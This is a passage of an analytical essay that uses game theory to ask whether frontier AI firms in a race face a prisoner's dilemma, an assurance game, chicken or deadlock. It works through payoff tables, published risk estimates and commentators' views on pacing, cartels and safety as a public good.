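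A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected in the comments that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of doom, since the winner could shape the whole future. The reader also gave a more personal motive: someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may believe that a delay would mean their own death. This objection is serious for firms because it means joint restraint is not worth 0 to the people who decide. The author replied that few government officials think this way but that the heads of AI companies might well.

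The reader also doubted that losing to another human project would be so terrible, since the winner would probably share many of the loser's values. That is at least as plausible for two companies as for two countries, and a less harmful loss lowers the critical belief, which makes trust easier. But if losing did no harm and D were 9 times V, firms that put the chance of disaster below about 5 per cent would prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and the game would be deadlock.

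Another comment described a game in which any attack destroys everyone, so nobody has a reason to attack. In the essay's main model, the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so restraint is the best move only when disaster is certain. The author conceded that if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster later, restraint might be the best move over a much wider range of risk. Frontier firms keep developing AI after a rival gets ahead, so that version may fit them better.

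### A firm that trusts its own system

In all these models, both players have the same chance of losing control. But a firm might agree that the danger is real and still believe that its own system would be the safe one. This is the main objection to the assurance view, because T depends only on the danger from the firm's own AI.

In the essay's model with V = 10 and D = 90, a firm that puts the chance of disaster at 17.5 per cent whoever wins is in an assurance game, because racing alone is worth −7.5 to it and joint restraint is worth 0. If it instead puts the chance at 5 per cent with its own system and 30 per cent with its rival's, the average danger is the same, but the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is now worth 5, which is better than joint restraint, and a joint race is worth −14.5, which is better than the −34 from holding back alone. If its rival is equally confident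 in its own system, both firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each thinks the race is very dangerous.

The confidence has two effects. As in Tan's argument, it makes a rival's victory look worse, which matters only if the rival may race. It also makes the firm's own victory look better, which tempts the firm to race even if every rival stops. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of the first effect. A state that is 90 per cent sure it can control its own superintelligence builds it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will otherwise do so. If China were sure to hold back, a state that wanted only security would have no reason to accept the remaining 10 per cent risk, though a firm that wanted to win might still accept it.

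*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that defends the prisoner's dilemma view, argues that the dilemma will last as long as each player believes it can race and win. Overfishing becomes less tempting as the fish run out, but the prize for building AGI first does not shrink. The post concedes that if racing makes a loss of control more likely, the game moves towards a stag hunt.

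That concession matters because a firm cannot count on being as safe in a race as it would be without one. Grace doubted that anyone could be very sure of their own system when the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) later compared developers to cities racing to haul in wooden horses before their enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns nothing about its own horse by watching its neighbours pull in theirs.

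A confident firm also keeps its chance of winning when it agrees to go slowly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal sides that both pause each have an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. Suppose one side believed that racing carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster instead of 15, with the same gain in speed. It would prefer joint restraint only if C, the harm of a disaster relative to the value of winning, reached about 6.8 instead of 1.6. Confidence therefore makes an assurance game harder to reach but does not rule it out, since a firm that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should still prefer that everyone slow down.

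## The case that neither game fits

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game both assume that firms would rather all restrain than all race, and that a firm whose rival races would rather race too. People who think speed is good, or the danger slight, reject the first assumption. The second is false in a game of chicken, where a firm whose rival races would rather hold back. Other critics accept both assumptions but suspect that firms want joint restraint to protect their profits, in which case the public might be better off without it.

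### Deadlock, or why slow down at all?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on frontier firms to practise pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, an article in a newsletter on technology and business strategy, rejects the premise of such calls. He doubts that anyone can foresee the future and prefers "faith in humanity figuring things out along the way". He objects in particular to a philosophy that gives everyone who may ever exist the same moral weight as people alive today, because it makes almost any sacrifice of innovation and freedom look worthwhile.

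*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the positive case for speed. It predicts that AI will bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to "billions of people alive today". It adds that hardly anyone demands a forecast for the next billion years when making decisions about anything else.

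Others think moving faster might be safer. Grace, who wanted people to take a slowdown seriously, listed several arguments for this view. Faster work now might make progress smoother or force it to be slower later, and safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system exists. If any of these arguments is right, joint restraint costs firms revenue and may not improve safety, so the payoff from joint restraint (R) could fall below the payoff from joint racing (P).

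These are mostly arguments about what is good for the world, and a firm's payoffs are different. If AI helps to find a cure for a disease, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the firm that supplied the AI may earn little more than a subscription fee. The public could therefore be right to want the race to continue even if every firm would be glad to end it. The firms are in deadlock only if their own leaders prefer the race.

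The firms' leaders say they would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours on 12 September. Such statements don't bind the firms, and even firms in deadlock, which prefer a race to mutual restraint, could have a reason to make them. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

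Thompson's objection also fails to address much of the danger. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet within as little as six months, which would matter even to people who don't care about the distant future. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a reply to opponents of an employees' letter on pacing, argues that the opponents' idea of fast progress is "super fast by historic standards, not all that fast". On this account, the two sides disagree mainly about what to expect from AI. People can reasonably prefer the race if they think AI will resemble earlier technologies, only quicker, but those who expect far more rapid change will put keeping control first.

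A different reply accepts the accelerationists' goal. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) adapts an old military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) has a similar theme and draws on the writer Stewart Brand. Brand thought that a durable society lets each of its layers, such as commerce, government and nature, move at its own pace. He warned that when commerce forces its own pace on nature, the forests and fisheries that commerce depends on disappear.

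To illustrate when the argument works, suppose racing produces 10 units of progress a year but carries a 25 per cent yearly chance that a disaster or a public backlash stops AI development for good. Development then lasts four years on average and produces 40 units. If a slower pace produces 6 units a year with a 10 per cent yearly chance of a stop, development lasts ten years on average and produces 60. In this example, an accelerationist should prefer the slower pace as long as it brings the yearly chance of a stop below 15 per cent.

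Whether pacing would reduce that chance so much is uncertain, though a backlash is a real possibility. Berkowitz describes data centres as unpopular and members of Congress as begging to stay in session to deal with AI. Even if Rao is right, it follows only that R is greater than P. A backlash, like a disaster, hits every firm, so one firm might still gain by speeding up while the others' restraint kept the public calm. Firms persuaded by Rao would no longer be in deadlock, but they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

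### A cartel in the name of safety

A prisoner's dilemma is bad for the players, but it can be good for everyone else. Suppose two shops sell the same product to 100 customers. Each item costs the shops 4, and they can charge either 10 or 8 for it. If both charge 10, they split the customers and each makes a profit of 300. If only one cuts its price to 8, it takes all the customers and makes 400, while the other makes nothing. So both cut their prices, and each makes 200. This prisoner's dilemma saves their customers 200 in total. An agreement to keep prices up would solve the shops' problem at the customers' expense, which is why competition law forbids it.

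The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that the AI race is a dilemma of this kind, because customers can easily change chatbots. When he asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, all of them said they could switch with a click. A firm that has spent billions on a model therefore can't simply collect the profits, because a rival will soon offer a better one. Doctorow compares this to a railway company that finishes its line only to find a faster one being built alongside.

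The firms could escape by agreeing not to compete, but he thinks such a pact would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models. Customers can run these models on their own computers, and he puts them only four months behind the best American ones. He thinks alarm about superintelligence deals with both problems, since a frightened government might permit the pact and ban the Chinese models.

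Doctorow has better evidence for a motive than for a plot. He recalls that large technology companies once secretly agreed not to poach each other's engineers, which shows that such firms will collude when it is profitable. But he sometimes overstates how easily customers leave. In his first article, he writes that "all of OpenAI's best customers" switched to Anthropic after one update. Two days later, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, he writes that "scores" did.

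Several others have noticed that a slowdown would suit the leading firms. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that a pause could put off stricter laws, burden smaller competitors with expensive safety standards, give firms time to recover what they have spent, and provide a respectable excuse if progress were stalling anyway. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench the leaders just as others are trying to catch up. In July, before the leaders' joint calls, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised a related worry in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), a conversation with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini. He defends open models as vital to security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a handful of frontier firms came to dominate. Investors like Horowitz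 have their own interest in open models, since start-ups can build on them without depending on a frontier firm.

All of this could be true without anyone lying. Thompson believes that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, and argues that slower progress would also ease business problems that rapid improvement has created for the firms. The political scientist David Karpf also thinks Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

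Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who would work inside each firm with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people invested in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will soon apply for a job there.

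In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the essay, Karpf goes further and says that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong, because the two overlap at least partly if a disaster would ruin Anthropic too. The case for an assurance game depends on that overlap.

Berkowitz reports that late on the day of the endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, it would prove that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

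Whether firms slow down is a poor test of their sincerity. In either game, a sincere firm would keep racing if it expected its rivals to. OpenAI and Anthropic could try to slow down together, but they would still face Google, Musk's company and the Chinese developers, and they might be breaking competition law. A voluntary agreement to stop competing would also prove little, because a cartel would want the same agreement.

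The terms firms ask for might reveal more. A safety agreement has to limit the development of dangerous systems. It doesn't need to fix prices or restrict models too weak to do serious harm, so a firm that asked for those things would deserve suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao dismiss the firms' request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse, yet still propose a way to hold talks on safety.

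Some terms fit both readings. Amodei's plan would restrict exports of AI chips to countries and companies that won't put safety first. This would shield American firms from Chinese competition, as Doctorow would expect. But Amodei says democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows, so a sincere agreement would need to protect that lead too.

Profit can also make a useful agreement easier to keep. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has T = 60, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 5, and joint restraint saves each firm 15 in spending that only the race made necessary. R then rises to 65, which exceeds T, so the game becomes an assurance game with a critical belief of 0.8. Whether the public should welcome that depends on how dangerous AI is. If AI is about as risky as other software, customers give up better and cheaper products and get little in return. If the race could kill them, they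 should be willing to pay higher prices to end it, whatever the firms' motives.

### Chicken, where trust works backwards

A firm can be in a game of chicken if it believes that coming first is very valuable, that coming second is bearable, and that a second racer adds a great deal of danger. In that game, it would rather yield than have both firms race.

Suppose winning is worth 100, second place 40 and a disaster −100. A lone racer always wins and runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If both firms race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 50 per cent. If neither races, the chances of winning are still even and there is no risk. A firm's expected payoff is then 80 if it races alone (T), 70 if neither races (R), 26 if only its rival races (S) and −15 if both race (P). With these payoffs, a firm does better to race only if it is more than about 80 per cent sure its rival will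 hold back, whereas in an assurance game that confidence would be a reason to hold back too.

Each firm therefore wants its rivals to believe that it can no longer afford to slow down, so it might sign enormous contracts for computing power or promise investors a rapid succession of models. If two firms do this at once, they get the outcome both fear most. If only one does, the firm that worries less about the danger will probably win, because the other has more reason to give way.

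However, changing one number can turn the example into either game. If second place is worth −50 instead of 40, because the firm dreads what its rival would do with the technology, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone racer runs a 40 per cent risk instead of 10 per cent, the game becomes an assurance game, though only narrowly.

Firms playing chicken would also avoid admitting that they were afraid, but in September 2026 several leaders admitted it on the same day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a growing agreement among AI's builders that a slowdown might be necessary but that no single firm could risk slowing down alone. If that is what they believe, they would rather all keep racing (P) than slow down alone (S), so they are not playing chicken. But this doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as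 the headline says, because slowing down alone is also a firm's worst outcome in an assurance game.

### More than two speeds

These games all give a firm two moves, but real firms choose among many speeds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as developing AI faster when society can cope and slower when it can't, and complains that nobody has settled what this would mean in practice. Firms could also slow only some kinds of work. *Should we pace AI self improvement* reads the employees' letter as being about AI that automates AI research. Firms could restrain that work while still competing on products and prices, which would answer part of Doctorow's complaint.

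When firms can choose among many speeds, they can be in both games at once. Suppose speed is measured in steps above a safe pace, and a firm's payoff is 50, plus 10 for every step it is ahead of its rival (or minus 10 for every step behind), minus twice the square of the faster firm's speed. The last term represents the danger to both firms. If each firm can choose only between the safe pace and one step above it, then T = 58, R = 50, P = 48 and S = 38. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm gains by speeding up while its rival stays at the safe pace. If the only alternative to the safe pace is six steps above it, then T = 38, R = 50, P = −22 and S = −82. This is an assurance game, and a firm loses by speeding up while its rival stays at the safe pace.

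If the firms can choose any speed, each does best to match its rival's speed if that is 2.5 steps or more, and to go at 2.5 if its rival is slower. Trust could therefore slow them from a reckless race to 2.5 steps, but no further. Both would prefer the safe pace, but to reach it they would need something that changed the payoffs, such as a penalty.

Firms' preferences also differ. A leader may welcome a pause that preserves its position, while a firm that is behind may see the same pause as a chance to catch up or as a barrier to ever doing so. One firm may therefore have the payoffs of an assurance game while another has those of deadlock.

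Payoffs also don't stay the same for long. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown after pointedly staying out of earlier ones. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Leicht expects the speed of progress itself to alarm people eventually. If it does, firms that now prefer to race may come to prefer joint restraint, but by then they may have borrowed and built so much in expectation of rapid growth that slowing down would cost them far more.

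## How much danger turns one game into the other

The more dangerous racing is, the less racing alone (T) is worth compared with joint restraint (R), so at some level of danger a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. We can estimate that level roughly with simple arithmetic, which also shows what else it depends on.

### A table in which only the danger changes

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same move, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins with probability w. Joint restraint is safe, but if either firm races, there is a probability d of a disaster that wipes out the prize. The expected payoffs are

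T = 100w(1 − d)

R = 50

P = 50(1 − d)

S = 100(1 − w)(1 − d).

If a lone racer wins nine times out of ten (w = 0.9), the payoffs change with the danger as follows:

| Chance of disaster, d | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 50 | 45 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 30% | 63 | 50 | 35 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 50% | 45 | 50 | 25 | 5 | Assurance game | 0.80 |
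| 70% | 27 | 50 | 15 | 3 | Assurance game | 0.34 |

R is greater than P whenever there is any danger at all, and P is greater than S whenever racing improves a firm's chances. Only the order of T and R can change. They are equal when 100w(1 − d) = 50, which gives

d = 1 − 1/(2w).

If w is 0.9, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a risk of about 44 per cent. If racing alone gives only a slight advantage (w = 0.6), it changes at about 17 per cent. The threshold can never exceed 50 per cent, even for a firm certain to win by racing alone, because joint restraint already gives the firm half the prize on average.

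Just past the switch to an assurance game, a firm should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. With w at 0.9, the critical belief doesn't fall to one half until the risk reaches about 62 per cent. Between 44 and 62 per cent, a firm prefers joint restraint but should race if it thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back.

### What else a firm would lose

A disaster could cost a firm more than the prize. It might destroy the business the firm already has, or kill the people who run it. If this further loss is L, then T falls to 100w(1 − d) − Ld, and the switch comes at

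d = (100w − 50) / (100w + L).

With w at 0.9 and L equal to the prize, the threshold is 40/190, or about 21 per cent, less than half what it was. If L is three times the prize, the threshold falls to about 10 per cent. Firms also need less trust when L is larger. At a 25 per cent risk, the critical belief is 0.80 if L equals the prize and 0.34 if L is three times the prize.

A valuable second place has the same effect. If the runner-up gets 50 instead of nothing, the threshold is again 21 per cent. It depends on how much worse a disaster would be than coming second, relative to how much better it is to come first than second. Both differences are 50 here, just as both were 100 when the loser got nothing and L equalled the prize.

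### The suicide region

L affects only a firm's comparison of T with R. It cancels out of the comparison of P with S, as in Tan's argument that the size of a disaster will not deter anyone.

Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of values of AGI at which a player deploys it despite expecting a net loss. In the earlier example, deployment costs 10 and carries an even chance of a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. Deploying first is better than letting the rival deploy if a working AGI is worth more than 20, but it has a positive expected value only if a working AGI is worth more than 1,020. Between those values, each player deploys to avoid coming second, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

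If the loss in a disaster doubles to 2,000, the top of the region rises to 2,020 while the bottom stays at 20, so greater danger widens the region. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerted everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

That goes too far, because a warning shot that made firms revise d or L upwards would lower T and leave R unchanged, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The firms might still race out of habit and mistrust, as Tan expects. But a disaster that everyone saw would also give each firm some reason to think its rivals were frightened, and in an assurance game that could be enough to stop them racing.

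Tan's main remedy is to require a developer to put money into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deploying an AGI. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to be made in advance because a catastrophe may leave nobody to collect a penalty. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice each player's loss, or 2,000 in the example with a loss of 1,000. That would raise the bottom of the region from 20 to 2,020, the value at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together.

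This calculation assumes the developer loses the deposit only if disaster strikes, but under the proposal, anyone who deployed without a certificate would lose it. If the penalty were certain, it would need to be only 1,000 in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin and thinks the scheme suits disasters that people would survive.

Such disasters could still be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that rogue agents taking over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court could make a rich company pay at least part of that.

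### When racing makes both firms richer

In the table, the prize is the same size however fast the firms go, but faster progress may bring more revenue. If racing by either or both firms raised the prize from 100 to 125, two firms with w at 0.9 would be in deadlock at risks below 20 per cent, because each would get more from a joint race than from joint restraint. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma between 20 and about 56 per cent, and in an assurance game above that.

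The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh build their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* around this growth in profits. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster may strike at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that either stays the same or increases as the firm gets further above the threshold. Two firms that pace themselves move along the threshold together at speed g.

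A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. With α = 2 and β = 1, one unit of progress multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. Since α is always greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster's only effect on the firms is to end both firms' profits permanently.

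Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth the same to the firms as the changing hazard they actually face. Their main theorem compares it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that two level firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, they are better off racing. The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. If the hazard is larger than this, it pays to slow down for a while even against such a rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

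| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Nearest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Both race, or both pace | Assurance game |
| Above 1.0 | Both pace | Neither: slowing pays even against a racer |

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with it give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

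The prisoner's dilemma does not appear in this table because each firm immediately sees what its rival is doing. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing gets T only briefly, because its rival speeds up too and both end up in a race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level on the threshold can keep pacing forever if and only if each prefers this to an endless joint race. The threat of such a race deters them from breaking away. The temptation to break away returns if firms can hide their progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists, firms with too little faith in each other's rationality race until disaster strikes.

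### Why the leader won't slow down alone

One of the paper's examples shows what a leader risks by slowing down first. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs. The leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival, at 0.10, is racing. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again.

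For each unit of its initial rate of profit, the leader gets 0.3396 from this failed attempt and 0.3448 from racing throughout. It gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. Slowing down alone is therefore a mistake, but it lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent.

If the rival slows down once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370 under the model's formulas, which is better than racing. The leader should try it if it sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will respond in kind. That threshold is far below the 80 per cent in the one-shot game, because here the leader can watch what its rival does and start racing again if it guessed wrong.

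However, the leader still has to give up its lead. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.6 and everything else is the same. Two firms that are level would then prefer pacing, which is worth 0.400 to each, over racing, which is worth 0.385. But slowing down at once is worth at most 0.370 to the leader. It would do better to keep racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down after catching up. A slowdown that suits level firms may therefore not suit a firm that is ahead, unless the terms let it keep some of its lead.

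### Deadlock at the public's expense

Below the lower cutoff, the firms don't want a slowdown. With a constant hazard of 0.4 in the same example, an endless joint race is worth 0.417 to each firm, while joint pacing is worth 0.400. The race carries a 33 per cent chance of disaster in the first unit of time alone, but profits grow quickly enough to make up for it.

Everyone outside the firms would bear the same risk of disaster as the firms but get no share of the profits. A race that the public badly wants to end can therefore be, for the firms in it, a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

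Even firms that cooperate may not choose the safest course. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Such an agreement would end the race, but the development would still be dangerous.

### What people think the danger is

Several people who work on AI have estimated the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI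 Labs, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

If we take these figures as values of d and set w at 0.9, everyone except Yampolskiy is below the 44 per cent threshold. A firm that stood to lose only the prize would be in a prisoner's dilemma on any of the other estimates. The next table shows how large the further loss, L, would have to be to make it an assurance game, in multiples of the prize:

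| Chance of disaster | w = 0.6 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 20% | None needed | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 25% | None needed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An executive who expects a disaster to kill them and their family could easily count that as more than three times as bad as winning is good. If L is three times the prize, w is 0.9 and the risk is 20 per cent, the game is an assurance game with a critical belief of 0.46. A shareholder who thinks only of the shares' value might count no further loss.

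These estimates are very rough. Axios points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quotes Hinton as saying that giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". People also define doom differently, with some meaning extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly".

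A more basic difficulty is that the estimates don't measure d. T depends on the danger when one firm races while the others hold back, but the estimates are people's overall expectations for a world in which several firms are racing. A lone racer might take more care because nobody is close behind. If that reduced the risk from 25 to 10 per cent, the loss needed for an assurance game with w at 0.9 would rise from 0.7 to 3.1 times the prize.

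Joint restraint would still carry some risk. Amodei believes an extra year or two to work on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk. If joint restraint only halved a 25 per cent risk, the loss would have to be 1.9 times the prize, instead of 0.7 times, to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Both corrections make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. But a disaster far smaller than extinction could bankrupt the firm that caused it or lead a government to shut the firm down. Estimates of extinction risk don't include such disasters, so a firm's chance of ruin from racing may be higher than those estimates, which would make an assurance game more likely.

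The firms also influence the risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on what developers and societies do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A firm that agrees may trust its own systems more than its rivals', and that confidence raises T.

### What leading is worth

Estimates of the prize are no better. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, and Axios reported that a sale of its shares could value the company at $2 trillion. Neither figure measures the difference in value between coming first and second. An addressable market is all the revenue that sellers of a product might compete for, so no single firm would expect to get all of it. The $2 trillion is what investors might pay for a firm that is ahead now but may yet lose.

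That difference has a large effect on the threshold. Suppose the winner would be worth $2 trillion, a disaster would leave both firms worth nothing, and w is 0.9:

| Value of the runner-up | Risk at which the game becomes an assurance game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| $0.5 trillion | 32% |
| $1 trillion | 21% |
| $1.5 trillion | 10% |

A firm that cared only about its market value could therefore be in an assurance game. This would be so at a 25 per cent risk if the runner-up were worth more than about $0.8 trillion, and at a 10 per cent risk if it were worth more than about $1.5 trillion. But if the winner were worth $10 trillion and the runner-up only $1 trillion, the threshold would be about 40 per cent, well above the estimates by Amodei, Musk and Hinton.

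Market growth can therefore push firms back towards a prisoner's dilemma if most of the gain goes to the winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, which makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

Firms that care only about profits may not want even a joint slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evenly matched firms prefer to slow down together only if the hazard, meaning the yearly risk of disaster, exceeds the profit growth they would give up. A 10 per cent chance of disaster spread evenly over a decade is a hazard of about 1 per cent a year, so the firms would accept a slowdown only if it reduced their profit growth by less than about one percentage point a year, which is very little in an industry growing this fast. If the chance were 25 per cent and all of it fell within two years,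 they would accept a reduction of up to about 14 points a year.

Amodei argues that firms can coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. They may keep their positions relative to one another, but all of them could still earn less than they would by racing.

The published estimates are therefore compatible with deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But they make it hard to argue that a risk of 10 or 20 per cent is enough to make firms that care only about money want joint restraint. With w at 0.9, such firms would want it only if slowing down loses them little revenue and second place is worth at least about half as much as first at a 20 per cent risk, or three quarters as much at 10 per cent. Otherwise, the race can be an assurance game only if people at the firms also count losses that never appear in the accounts, such as their own lives or everyone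 else's.

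## Whether safety is a public good that firms can free-ride on

Many of the losses that never appear in a firm's accounts fall on other people. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision and who neither pay nor are paid for it. Safety work creates benefits of this kind. If a firm publishes a way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users, its rivals can use the method and the public is safer. Once published, the method is a public good, because people can benefit from it without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. A firm that uses it but does no such research itself is free riding.

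Whether every firm will leave safety to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma, depends on how the firms' contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. In the first, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the second, the "weakest link" case, attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, so only the smallest contribution counts. In the third, the "best shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so only the largest contribution counts.

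### One cost, three games

Suppose each of three firms can do a piece of safety work that costs it 6. In the sum case, each contribution is worth 4 to every firm. In the weakest-link case, every firm gets 10, but only if all three contribute. In the best-shot case, every firm gets 10 if anyone contributes. The payoffs to a single firm are then:

| How contributions combine | All contribute | Firm shirks alone | Nobody contributes | Firm contributes alone | Game |
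|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 8 | 0 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | 4 | 0 | 0 | −6 | Assurance game |
| Best shot | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Chicken |

In the sum case, a firm that contributes spends 6 and gets back 4, so it loses 2 whatever the others do. Yet each contribution is worth 12 to the three firms together.

In the weakest-link case, a firm can't free-ride, because its own shirking destroys the benefit. It should contribute if it is at least 60 per cent sure that both other firms will. If those two decide independently, it has to be about 77 per cent sure that each will contribute.

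In the best-shot case, a firm would rather do the work than see it left undone, but it would much rather another firm did it. This is a borderline form of chicken, since a firm gets 4 from contributing whether or not the others do. The danger is that every firm waits for another to contribute. In the equilibrium where all three firms decide at random whether to contribute, with the same odds, each contributes about 23 per cent of the time, and there is a 46 per cent chance that nobody does.

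Varian lets people choose how much effort to make and gets similar results. When efforts add up, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to cost sets the highest level of effort the group can sustain, because any effort above the group's minimum is wasted. Adding people then makes the system less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a high cost of effort.

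Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in sequence and found that, as theory predicts, they free-rode least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. But moving in sequence makes the weakest-link case easier, because the first person can count on the next to match a useful effort. AI firms often lack that assurance because they can't see what their rivals have done.

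### Which kind of safety work is which

Progress in published alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is mostly the sum of many modest findings that any firm can use. If one breakthrough would solve the problem, the research is a best-shot good instead. In both cases a firm can gain by letting others fund the work. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves this out, because its safety threshold rises at a fixed rate without either firm funding the progress. If the firms had to fund it themselves, free riding could slow it, and they would then have to slow down more to stay safe.

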